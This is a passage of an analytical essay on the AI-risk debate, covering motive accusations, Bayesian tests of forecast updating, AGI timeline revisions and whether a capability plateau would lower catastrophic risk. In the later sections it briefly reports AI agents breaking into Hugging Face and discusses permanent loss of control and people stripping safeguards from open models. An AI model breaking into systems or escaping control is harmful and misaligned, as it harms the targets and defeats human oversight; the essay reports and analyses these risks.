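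Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, says there is "a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday, according to *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026). To reach exactly zero, he would have to rule out catastrophe in every scenario he considers possible, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify that. It is much easier to defend his more modest claim that predictions of extinction within a few years have no scientific basis, which is also reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings* (CBS News, 2026).

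Both men run companies that profit from AI and would lose money if governments restricted it. That gives them a reason to call AI safe, but not to call it weak. The investor Marc Andreessen made a stronger claim about AI's capability than either of them. Hale (2026), in ‘We crossed that about 3 months ago’, reports that he said in June 2026 that AI had passed human level about three months earlier. Critics who suspect that commercial interest motivates capability skepticism have to explain why so many people with that interest say AI is highly capable.

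### An argument from impossibility

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: Artificial Intelligence without Fear* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith base their reassurance about AI directly on the limits of its capability. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a form a computer could run. They conclude that a machine equal to human intelligence is impossible, not merely distant.

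Most capability skepticism lacks a reason to be nearly certain that the stall will last forever, but their argument, if sound, provides one. Their reassurance that machines won't take over would then follow from their forecast, and we wouldn't need a convenient motive to explain it.

Someone who dismisses AI risk because they doubt AI's capabilities has to rule out several possibilities. A machine might match or beat people without imitating the brain, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. It might also do great harm without matching people at everything, and criminals could misuse weaker systems.

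The proof may also contain a mistake. Suppose a reader thinks it is 95 percent likely to be sound. If it isn't, the reader would give human-level AI an 80 percent chance and put the risk from such AI, if it is built, at 10 percent. The remaining risk is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.4 percent. That is far below the 8 percent the reader would estimate without the proof, but some people would still worry about it.

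The fourth check is hard to apply here. Landgrebe and Smith argued that machines would not master human language, and ChatGPT came out a few months after their book. They can reply that fluent conversation isn't mastery. To test the claim, a reader would need them to name a task that a machine could never do and say how they would view the danger if a machine did it.

### What one change of reasons is worth

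Suppose a critic finds that a commentator really has switched from one reason for being unconcerned to another. Before finding this, the critic thought there was a 30 percent chance that a motive was shaping the commentator's view. Suppose that such a switch is 60 percent likely if there is a motive and 30 percent likely if there isn't, since people also switch for innocent reasons. Bayes' theorem gives

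P(motive | switch) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.39 ≈ 46%

The critic should become more suspicious, but it is still slightly more likely than not that no motive is at work. Other findings would change the 30 percent by different amounts:

| What the critic finds | Likely if there is a motive | Likely if there isn't | Chance of a motive afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One switch of reasons | 60% | 30% | 46% |
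| One switch, in a debate where everyone's reasons are changing | 60% | 50% | 34% |
| Two independent switches | 36% | 9% | 63% |
| The person turns down evidence that would have helped their case | 10% | 30% | 12.5% |

All of these likelihoods are invented, and a critic who dislikes the commentator will be tempted to choose ones that favor the accusation. The row for two switches is also valid only if the switches are independent. If the same event caused both, such as a new model that changed the debate, the second adds little evidence to the first.

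### A motive does not make the forecast false

The most common mistake is the genetic fallacy, where a critic finds that someone wants AI to stall and treats this as refuting their forecast that it will.

A motive does affect how much anyone should rely on the person's word. Suppose a reader gives AI a 20 percent chance of stalling by 2030, then hears an expert predict that it will. If an unbiased expert would predict a stall 80 percent of the time when one is coming and 40 percent of the time when it isn't, the reader should raise the estimate to 33 percent. If the expert would predict a stall whatever the evidence, the prediction contains no information and the estimate should stay at 20 percent. If there is a 46 percent chance that the expert is biased in this way, the estimate should rise to about 25 percent.

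Even a proven motive only returns the reader's estimate to 20 percent, where it was before the expert spoke, as long as the expert's wishes have nothing to do with whether AI will stall. To go lower, the reader needs evidence about AI.

The calculation also applies only when the reader takes the expert's word. If the expert gives an argument that the reader can check, the reader can judge it without knowing anything about the expert. Swoboda and colleagues, for example, reconstruct popular arguments against existential risk as premises and conclusions, and treat the identity of whoever put them forward as having little or no relevance.

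### How accusations harden the dispute

Both sides made accusations in the fall of 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Huang said that people who issue such warnings must have "ulterior reasons". LeCun said that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push", and called Anthropic's chief executive "deluded". Messer (2026) wrote in *The death of humanity* that everyone selling the story of extinction "is selling you something". People worried about AI risk have long accused skeptics of protecting their careers and stock options.

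Accusations like these probably make people less willing to change their minds. People who are accused can't prove that they have no hidden motive, and they may reasonably conclude that their critic has stopped listening. If they then changed their minds, they would seem to be admitting to the motive. Their allies also have a new reason to defend them, which strengthens the group loyalty that Russell blamed for some of the skepticism.

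Marcus handled Coxon's warning better. He objected to the attacks on Coxon's character and accepted that the fear was sincere, partly because Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, had publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He then argued bluntly that the fear was mistaken, which gave Coxon's side an argument to answer.

Never mentioning motives has a drawback too, because motivated reasoning may be a real source of error in this debate. Critics can raise it without claiming to know what anyone is thinking. If a person gave one reason for dismissing AI risk in 2023 and a different one in 2026, critics can point this out and ask what changed and what would make the person more worried now. Critics should ask themselves the same kind of question. Worried people may be swayed by loyalty to their friends or a wish to be proved right, though many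 of them also love technology and would be delighted to learn that advanced AI is safe to build.

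## Reading too much into each AI advance

Each time a new model impresses them, worried observers may raise their estimate of the danger by more than the news justifies, which is the opposite of the mistake critics attribute to skeptics. This over-reading is hard to prove because people disagree about what any one result means. But a rational person's probabilities must follow certain patterns over time, and a critic can look for those patterns without settling that disagreement.

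### Expecting to be more worried later

A common rule is that forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next revise a forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, thinks a sane person's beliefs should follow "a random epistemic walk".

In *Rational predictions often update predictably*, Lewis (2023) quotes this remark and shows that the rule is too strict. Only the average revision has to be zero, as in the earlier example of Alice. Someone who gives AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2040 might expect next year's news to raise that estimate to 84 percent with 75 percent probability and lower it to 68 percent with 25 percent probability. The average is still 80 percent, although a rise is three times as likely as a fall.

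Forecasts on questions with a deadline often move repeatedly in one direction. A reader of *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* gave the example of rolling a ten-sided die once a day for ten days. The chance of rolling at least one zero starts at 65 percent. Each day without a zero lowers it, to 61 percent after the first roll and 10 percent before the last, even if the forecaster makes no mistakes. So a person whose fear of AI has risen five times in a row may have reasoned correctly each time.

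People break the rule when they expect their estimate to rise on average. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that many people who hadn't worried about AI became much more worried after trying GPT-4. He thought this could make sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so much so soon, or if they had also learned something else, for example that experts were signing letters and quitting their jobs.

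Raising an estimate of AI risk after a new model appears makes less sense for someone who expected the model. Suppose they put the risk at 5 percent, are 90 percent sure that a much better model will appear next year, and know that using it would raise their estimate to 15 percent. For these numbers to be consistent, their estimate if no such model appears would have to be (5 − 0.9 × 15) / 0.1, or −85 percent, which is impossible. Either their estimate is too low today or their reaction next year will be too strong, but the inconsistency alone doesn't show which.

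### How much a forecast should move

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) derives a second rule, about how far a forecast moves in total. People who keep changing their minds by large amounts should, on average, be getting closer to certainty. If they aren't, they may be reacting to noise.

To measure movement, square each change in the probability p and add up the squares. To measure uncertainty, use p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100 percent. For a rational forecaster,

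expected sum of (change in p)² = expected fall in p(1 − p)

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. The chance of two heads starts at 25 percent, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50 percent and then goes to 0 or 100 percent, a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the starting uncertainty.

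The proof is short. For one revision from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A rational forecaster's q equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. It is positive whenever a forecast moves toward 50 percent, and a long run of positive values is a warning sign that the forecaster is not updating rationally. Augenblick and Rabin show that people who overreact to news, or who neglect what they already knew, tend to produce this pattern.

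A worried observer's estimate of the risk might go from 20 percent to 35, 25, 40 and then 30 as four new models come out. The squared changes are 0.0225, 0.01, 0.0225 and 0.01, which add up to 0.065. The observer's uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), should have fallen by about that much, but it rose from 0.16 to 0.21. This suggests that the observer read too much into the new models.

This doesn't prove that the observer is over-reading, because the rule concerns averages and four surprising models could have come out by chance. Augenblick and Rabin also worked out how much movement in a single series would be strong evidence of over-reading. For a question that starts at 20 percent and eventually gets an answer, their formula gives a rational forecaster at most a 5 percent chance of total movement above 2.18. Our observer would need about 135 revisions of this size to pass that limit, which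 is deliberately cautious. The true limit is probably lower. The test is much stronger with many series. When more than 3,000 people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, their forecasts moved 20 percent more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others, so over-reading seems to be partly a personal habit.

Revising a forecast often can be reasonable. A forecast of 50 percent has a variance of 0.25, and a change of one percentage point reduces that by only 0.0001 on average. A rational person who always moved by one point would therefore make 2,500 revisions on average before reaching certainty. A commenter on *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* objected that news may not arrive so evenly. Someone who thinks catastrophe has a 50 percent chance of happening in the next ten years, and no chance afterwards,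 would lower their estimate by about a tenth of a point in a typical quiet week and make a large revision only if the catastrophe came.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. They used an experiment and data from betting and financial markets. If this holds for AI, the same person may read too much into a striking demonstration on social media and too little into a year of steady improvement.

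### Testing published forecasts

This test doesn't work on the best-known AI forecasts, because they are dates. In 2025 the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033. That could reflect a large or trivial change in belief, depending on how wide a range of dates the forecasters thought possible. Augenblick and Rabin prove that without this information, no amount of movement in a series of expected values can show that it is irrational.

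Medians are even less informative, because the first rule doesn't apply to them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 45 percent chance that AGI arrives in 2030 and a 55 percent chance that it arrives in 2060. Their median is 2060, and learning the actual date can only leave it there or move it to 2030.

This matters for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median AGI dates of two of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland (the elifland of the 2022 forum post). They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

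| Forecast as of | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

By April 2026 both had moved about a year and a half earlier again, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo made his biggest changes before 2021, moving from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in November 2020, though the 2018 figure is reconstructed from the 30 percent chance he then gave to human-level AI by 2040.

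Lifland also gave some probabilities for a fixed date, and the test does apply to those. In 2021 he saw a chance of a little over 10 percent that transformative AI would arrive by 2036. In July 2022 he put it at about 20 percent, and by January 2026 his median of 2035 implied slightly more than 50 percent for AGI. His uncertainty about 2036 therefore rose from about 0.09 to 0.25 when it should have fallen by as much as his forecast moved. (The definitions of the two kinds of AI differ somewhat.)

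By this measure, Lifland seems to read too much into the news, but a forecaster who started too low could show the same climb from 10 to 50 percent. Someone who is right to start at 10 percent has at most a one in five chance of ever reaching 50, so either something fairly unlikely happened or one of Lifland's estimates was wrong. The early estimate is more likely to be the wrong one, since he wrote in 2022 that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated progress" on two AI benchmarks.

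A crowd's forecasts may be less prone to such errors. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested whether forecasts on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions, covering all subjects, tended to keep moving in one direction. It found that forecasts were slightly more likely to fall the day after they rose, probably because of noise on questions with few forecasters. Forecasts on the most popular questions had a little momentum from one day to the next, but none over two days.

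### Reasoning models and the time-horizon chart

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours and takes AI risk very seriously, has described several times when he read too much into an AI advance. The first was in late 2024, after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering. Enthusiasts hoped that training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, would also make AI good at messier work. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, says he was among those who got "super excited". During 2025 it became clear that the models were much better at mathematics and coding but still couldn't reliably book a flight or organize an event.

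The models had been as good at mathematics as they looked, but it was wrong to assume that the improvement would spread to everything else. Wiblin also points out that excited readers expected faster progress than the forecasts they were relying on. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than in their story, but many readers took the story as the prediction.

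Wiblin made a similar mistake with METR's chart of time horizons. He had cited it as strong evidence that AI would soon run AI research by itself. In a follow-up from July, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), he gives four reasons for caution:

- The tasks are cleanly specified software work, which may be what AI does best.
- Coding is only one part of AI research, and a shrinking part of what the companies' staff do.
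- The people METR times are new to the code. Someone who knew it well might need as little as a tenth of the time in some cases.
- The headline figure is for tasks that AI completes half the time. METR's rule of thumb is that a model always succeeds at a third of such tasks, sometimes at another third, and never at the rest.

The third point would change the level of the chart more than its slope. Where it applies in full, it cuts a 20-hour horizon to 2 hours, a loss of only 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The fourth point would matter more to a company that wants to replace its staff, because extra attempts don't help with tasks that a model never completes.

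In the same episode Wiblin listed what had changed his mind in 2026, and the latest points on METR's chart weren't on the list. He found them impressive, but they continued a trend he already expected. This is how someone following the first rule should treat a new point on a trend. (Lewis notes that it still justifies a small revision, because nobody was certain that the trend would continue.)

Wiblin has also twice read too much into reassuring evidence, which a wish to be alarmed wouldn't explain. In January 2026 he argued that much of the recent progress came from giving models more time to think, which was becoming so expensive that AI might soon cost more than people. By July he had largely withdrawn this, because Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had found that AI's cost on METR's tasks stayed at about 3 percent of a person's. That month he also thought AI had achieved less in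 mathematics than he had once hoped, but four months later Alpöge announced his computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### A revision that held up

Alarm was more justified in the winter of 2025–26. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop". Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Wiblin says that tens of thousands of programmers reported something similar about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and that he had not expected such useful agents for about another year.

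The AI Futures Project responded by greatly revising its forecast of when an "automated coder" will exist. By its definition, one exists once a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Most of their reasons were measurements. New models had stayed on the faster trend in time horizons, so both men shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Sales of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had reached a rate of $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release. A weaker reason was that Claude Opus 4.6, which they had already counted as a point on the trend, had impressed Kokotajlo. He therefore cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would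 need from three years to one. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

Later evidence supported the revision. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier again in August. They judged that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, up from about 65 percent in April, although they had dropped some of the older predictions from the comparison. Two of their new methods, based on sales and on how much AI speeds up programmers, gave Kokotajlo about the same date as the time horizons did. He took this as a reason for more confidence, but he had chosen the inputs to all three methods. The three forecasters accept that they may have been "subconsciously biased" toward their existing views, though they tried to prevent this by not looking at the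 results while choosing inputs.

### From capability to danger

People can over-read an AI advance's capability by raising p, the chance of rapid progress, too much, or over-read its danger by raising R, the risk if progress is rapid, when the advance is evidence only about p.

Using the earlier figures of 10 percent risk if progress is rapid and 2 percent if it is slow, someone who raises their estimate of the chance of rapid progress from 10 to 30 percent should raise their total risk from 2.8 to 4.4 percent. If the same news also frightens them into doubling the risk under rapid progress to 20 percent, their total rises to 7.4 percent. The extra 3 points need support from other evidence, such as signs that developers can't control their systems. The July break-in at Hugging Face was evidence of that kind, unlike a better score on a coding test.

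A small pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute shows how separate the two judgments can be. Eight experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would at least triple in speed by 2029. The median was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters. When both groups assumed that AI already outperformed people at month-long research projects, their medians were 20.5 and 18 percent, so most of the disagreement disappeared.

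The same people still disagreed widely about what would follow. The survey covered four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median was above 18 percent for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. A large gap remained even when they supposed that progress had sped up threefold or tenfold. Some of this disagreement may still be about capability, because the experts generally took a threefold speedup to mean that AGI had arrived, and the superforecasters were split on this. With 18 participants, the numbers are only suggestive.

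People can overestimate the danger of a new AI system by applying arguments about extremely powerful AI to it. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere accepts that an arbitrarily powerful system would be very dangerous. But he doubts that much follows from this about specific near-term dangers, because the same problems may first appear in limited, less harmful forms. He also notes that some of the classic arguments were about machines quite unlike today's, so it is unclear which still apply.

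### Loyalty, reputation and the supply of arguments

Sempere's 2023 critique also gives the fullest account of why people worried about AI might be biased as a group. He mainly suspects a selection effect in the arguments people hear. A small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and nobody had put the same effort into finding arguments against. A fellow forecaster he quotes compared this to Christian apologetics. People who find the case absurd at first sight move on to other things, so the strongest version of their objection never gets written.

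This can mislead a listener who weighs every argument fairly. Suppose there are 20 equally good arguments on each side, and each one should multiply the odds of catastrophe by 1.2 if it supports worry or divide them by 1.2 if it supports skepticism. Someone who heard all 40 would keep their original estimate. If worried people have found 18 of theirs and skeptics only 2, the listener's odds go up by a factor of 1.2¹⁶, or about 18, and an estimate of 5 percent becomes 49 percent. To avoid this, the listener has to ask how hard anyone has looked for the missing arguments.

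Such selection doesn't make the conclusion false. Another forecaster in the same discussion pointed out that defenders of evolution, who were right, also accumulated many rebuttals. The imbalance has probably shrunk since 2023, because critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor have spent years developing opposing arguments.

Sempere also suspected social pressure. He had noticed that people often became more worried after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety organizations are, and thought that local leaders treated short timelines and high risk estimates as the rational view. He had been involved with a youth rationality camp connected with that community, and he observed that taking people out of their normal surroundings makes them more receptive to new ideas, true or false. Newcomers to the Bay Area may also become more worried because they learn more about AI there.

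Lifland's record contains a small example. He can't fully remember why his median moved from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, but thinks it was partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. If those people knew something he didn't, this was reasonable. If they had mostly been listening to one another, he was counting the same evidence several times. He had been more guarded in 2021, when he discounted the views of people in AI safety on the grounds that the field attracts those who expect AGI soon. (The survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security had the same problem.)

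There is less evidence of a wish to be proved right in the AI Futures Project's record. The group has a lot invested in short timelines, since its best-known work has 2027 in the title. Yet during 2025 two of its forecasters publicly moved their median estimates later, which led to headlines about an expert's delayed timeline for the destruction of humanity.

Sempere warns that his attempt to put an uneasy feeling into words could turn into rationalization, and that he was mostly arguing against views he had encountered between 2016 and 2019. He still takes AI risk seriously. He put the chance of doom at around 10 percent and objected to estimates of 70 or 80 percent and above.

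### The case for strong reactions

Worried observers can fairly reply that AI has repeatedly beaten forecasts, so people who reacted strongly often ended up nearer the truth than people who barely reacted. In the 2022 tournament, the group that expected more from AI was closer on all four AI benchmarks. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the site's forecast for a demanding version of AGI moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in one year. The forecast later moved back to November 2033, undoing only about two of the 26 years, even though the original shift looks like a wild overreaction.

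Worried people's short-range forecasts have also been fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group in which three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly right. Some have declined to follow the most dramatic predictions. When Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who has written about how AI might take over, put the chance at about 6 percent in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

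Being ahead of the crowd, however, is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems. Lewis imagines ten events to which the consensus gives a 90 percent chance each. Nine of them happen, so the consensus is well calibrated. A forecaster who says 99 percent every time will see the consensus move toward them nine times out of ten and look impressive. But their Brier score, which penalizes confident errors, is 0.196, worse than the consensus's 0.180, because the one confident miss outweighs the nine small gains. A run of AI surprises could make an overconfident enthusiast look good in the same way, especially since many of the surprises came from the same few underlying improvements.

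The reply also applies only to capability. People who expected more from AI can point to benchmarks and forecast dates that have already passed. Nobody has a comparable record for existential catastrophe, because a forecast for 2100 that hasn't come true yet can't be scored. Someone who has been right about AI progress five times in a row has earned some trust about the sixth advance, but much less about whether it will lead to catastrophe.

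## Whether a plateau would lower the long-run risk of catastrophe

If the capability skeptics are right and AI stops improving next year, how much safer the world becomes depends on how long the plateau lasts and what people do in the meantime. Skeptics who expect a plateau often don't say what kind they mean.

### A pause, a slower slope or a ceiling

The plateau might be a pause, in which researchers exhaust one method and spend years looking for another before making progress again. LeCun seems to expect this, since he thinks language models are a dead end and is building what he hopes will replace them. Progress might instead continue more slowly, so that AI takes forty years to achieve what enthusiasts expect in four. Or AI might reach a permanent ceiling, as Landgrebe and Smith believe it must.

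Only a permanent limit on AI capabilities would remove the risks of far more capable AI. A pause or slower progress would postpone those risks, and would lower them only if people were better prepared when such systems arrived. The skeptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study seem to have expected mainly a delay, since they put the chance of serious harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30 percent, not far below the concerned group's 40 percent.

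AI progress can slow down and still be fast. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends that the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group thinks people can slow superintelligence but can't prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Even under this plan, only 8 percent of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to the podcast page *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Few people who say that AI will stall can have such rapid change in mind.

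### State risk and step risk

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes two kinds of risk that respond differently to delay. State risk builds up for as long as a situation lasts. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk comes from moving into a new situation and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. The same entry calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

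AI also carries state risk, because people can misuse the systems that already exist. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that faces both kinds of risk. Running the current AI model creates a state hazard every month, and training a stronger one, whose properties nobody yet knows, creates a step hazard. A pause stops the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues. Slower development leaves the step hazard of each advance unchanged and adds months of state hazard. In this model, slowing down therefore adds risk, and it can lower total risk only if safety research makes the later steps less dangerous.

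A hazard is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already. If the yearly hazard h stays constant for t years, then

cumulative risk = 1 − exp(−ht)

Suppose that developing superhuman AI today carries a one-time catastrophic risk of 10 percent, and that the world without such AI faces a yearly risk of 0.1 percent from all causes. Developing it now gives a 90 percent chance of survival. Waiting 30 years carries a risk of 1 − exp(−0.03), or about 3 percent, before development begins. Waiting therefore improves the overall chance of survival only if the one-time risk falls below 1 − 0.9/exp(−0.03), or about 7.3 percent, by then. If people never develop superhuman AI, the cumulative risk reaches 10 percent after about 105 years.

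These numbers are invented, and the answer is sensitive to the hazard:

| Yearly hazard | Risk from waiting 30 years | Step risk must fall from 10% to below | A permanent plateau reaches 10% risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 9.7% | 1,054 years |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 7.3% | 105 years |
| 0.3% | 8.6% | 1.5% | 35 years |
| 1% | 25.9% | Waiting can't pay | 11 years |

Two people could agree completely about the danger of superhuman AI and still disagree about whether a 30-year stall would be good news, because one thinks the present world is much more dangerous than the other does.

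The calculation assumes that a successful crossing ends the yearly hazard. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gives reasons to expect some reduction, since an AI that does what people intend could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. If such an AI removed only half of the 0.1 percent hazard, the step risk would have to fall only to 8.6 percent for waiting to lower the total risk. If it removed none, people would face the same yearly hazard whether they waited or not, so any fall in the step risk would lower the total risk.

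### How long a wait is worth having

How much good a plateau does also depends on how quickly the step risk falls. If s is the step risk after t years of waiting, the chance of getting through both the wait and the crossing is

exp(−ht) × (1 − s)

Waiting another year helps as long as it raises the chance of a safe crossing, 1 − s, by a larger proportion than h. Take the 0.1 percent hazard again, and suppose the 10 percent step risk halves at regular intervals:

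| Step risk halves every | Best wait | Step risk by then | Total risk, including the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 years | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 10 years | 28 years | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| 30 years | 38 years | 4.1% | 7.7% |
| 50 years | 29 years | 6.7% | 9.4% |
| 100 years | None | 10% | 10% |

It is best to wait only briefly if safety research moves very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his more elaborate models.

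However, nobody chooses how long a natural plateau lasts. If the step risk halves every ten years, a 28-year plateau lowers the total risk from 10 percent to 4.2 percent. A century-long plateau lowers it only to 9.5 percent, nearly all of which accumulates during the wait.

Bostrom himself usually recommends much shorter delays, of a few years at most. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. His calculation counts only the interests of people alive today. If they have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could extend that to 1,400, launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent. In the formula, someone with 40 years left faces a yearly hazard of about 2.5 percent, 25 times the figure used above. A 30-year plateau would then give them a 53 percent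 chance of dying before superintelligence arrived.

That is a good reason for an elderly person to regret a stall, but it has little to do with whether humanity survives. Bostrom leaves that question for future work. In 2014 he seems to have leaned toward patience. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27* report that he thought the state risks of a world without advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of creating it.

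### What people could do with the time

A plateau would give people who worry about AI some of what they have been asking for. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that becomes necessary. A plateau would slow AI down even if those tools didn't exist yet, and would leave time to build them.

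A plateau could also help with international agreements. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) propose a treaty that limits the scale of AI training, tracks AI chips and bans research that leads toward superintelligence. They believe the treaty would work technically if governments adopted it today, but that new capabilities or methods could weaken it and that the political will doesn't exist yet. A plateau would hold capabilities steady while governments negotiated, but it might also convince them that a treaty was unnecessary.

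Gan shows how much a delay might achieve under favorable assumptions. In the full-speed scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgments, there is a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Gan compares this with a company that first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path while continuing safety research with its spare computing power. In one version, the risk falls to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

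Most of that reduction comes from the safety research, not from the passage of time. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of such research provides. A company whose progress stalls naturally also has little reason to behave like the one in the model. It is more likely to use its computing power to sell its existing products and look for a way past the obstacle. If safety research gets none of that computing power, the delay reduces the risk very little.

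The timing of the stall also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks and months after human-level systems exist but before anyone deploys them widely, because researchers can then test those systems and use them to help with the work. Before that point, they have only weaker precursors to study. He therefore advises reaching that stage quickly and then slowing down ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). A stall at today's level would come too early to follow this advice. He may be underrating today's systems, which already have much in common with human-level systems if present methods lead to human-level AI. But capability skeptics often say that present methods won't get there. If they are right, a new kind of AI will end the stall, and much of what researchers learned during it may not apply to the new systems.

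Researchers can make the best use of a plateau if AI progress later resumes along the same path, for example once more electricity or chips become available. They can make less use of it if progress has to start again from a different idea. Critics of language models usually predict this second kind of stall, so there is some tension between their forecast and the comfort people take from it.

Other preparations don't depend on the design of future AI. Hospitals can secure their networks, governments can stockpile vaccines and watch for new diseases, and courts can decide who is liable when an AI system does harm. These measures would be useful after either kind of stall.

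### What could get worse

If AI progress stopped now, today's AI would remain in use. In July 2026, agents built on existing models broke into Hugging Face, and older software could already propose thousands of potential chemical weapons. Misuse would also keep growing as more people learned what the systems could do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about losses from online crime, which the FBI put at nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected losses to reach $46 billion in 2031 even if AI progress is slow, and $70 billion if it is rapid.

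A plateau at the frontier would let everyone else catch up. The best models that anyone can download are months behind the leading commercial ones, and their makers can't withdraw them or reliably stop people from removing their safeguards. Gan cites an AI Futures Project estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers halted. After that, the most capable AI might be available to anyone with the hardware to run it. This would spread the means of defense as well as attack, so it needn't be a disaster, but the yearly risk of catastrophe could easily rise early in a plateau.

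The annual hazard could also fall over time. If it stays constant, the probability of catastrophe eventually approaches certainty. But if it starts at 0.3 percent a year and halves every ten years as defenses improve, the total risk over all future time is only about 4.2 percent. A permanent plateau could therefore be quite safe if defenses kept improving.

The effect of a pause depends largely on how it ends. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples every year whether or not AI is advancing. After a one-year delay, a company could therefore follow the same research path using an eighth of its computing power instead of half. Gan counts this as an advantage, because the rest can go to safety. But if the company went back to using half, it would have four times as much computing power for research as it would have had without the delay. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square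 root of computing power, so the company would advance twice as fast, or four times as fast after a two-year delay.

Whether progress would resume suddenly after a stall depends on what caused the stall. If developers run short of chips or electricity, they will accumulate little hardware, and progress would probably resume gradually. If they lack an idea but their products still make money, they may keep building data centers for years, and whoever has the idea could apply it at enormous scale almost at once. A stall that bankrupts AI companies would leave less hardware, though the chips already built would still exist.

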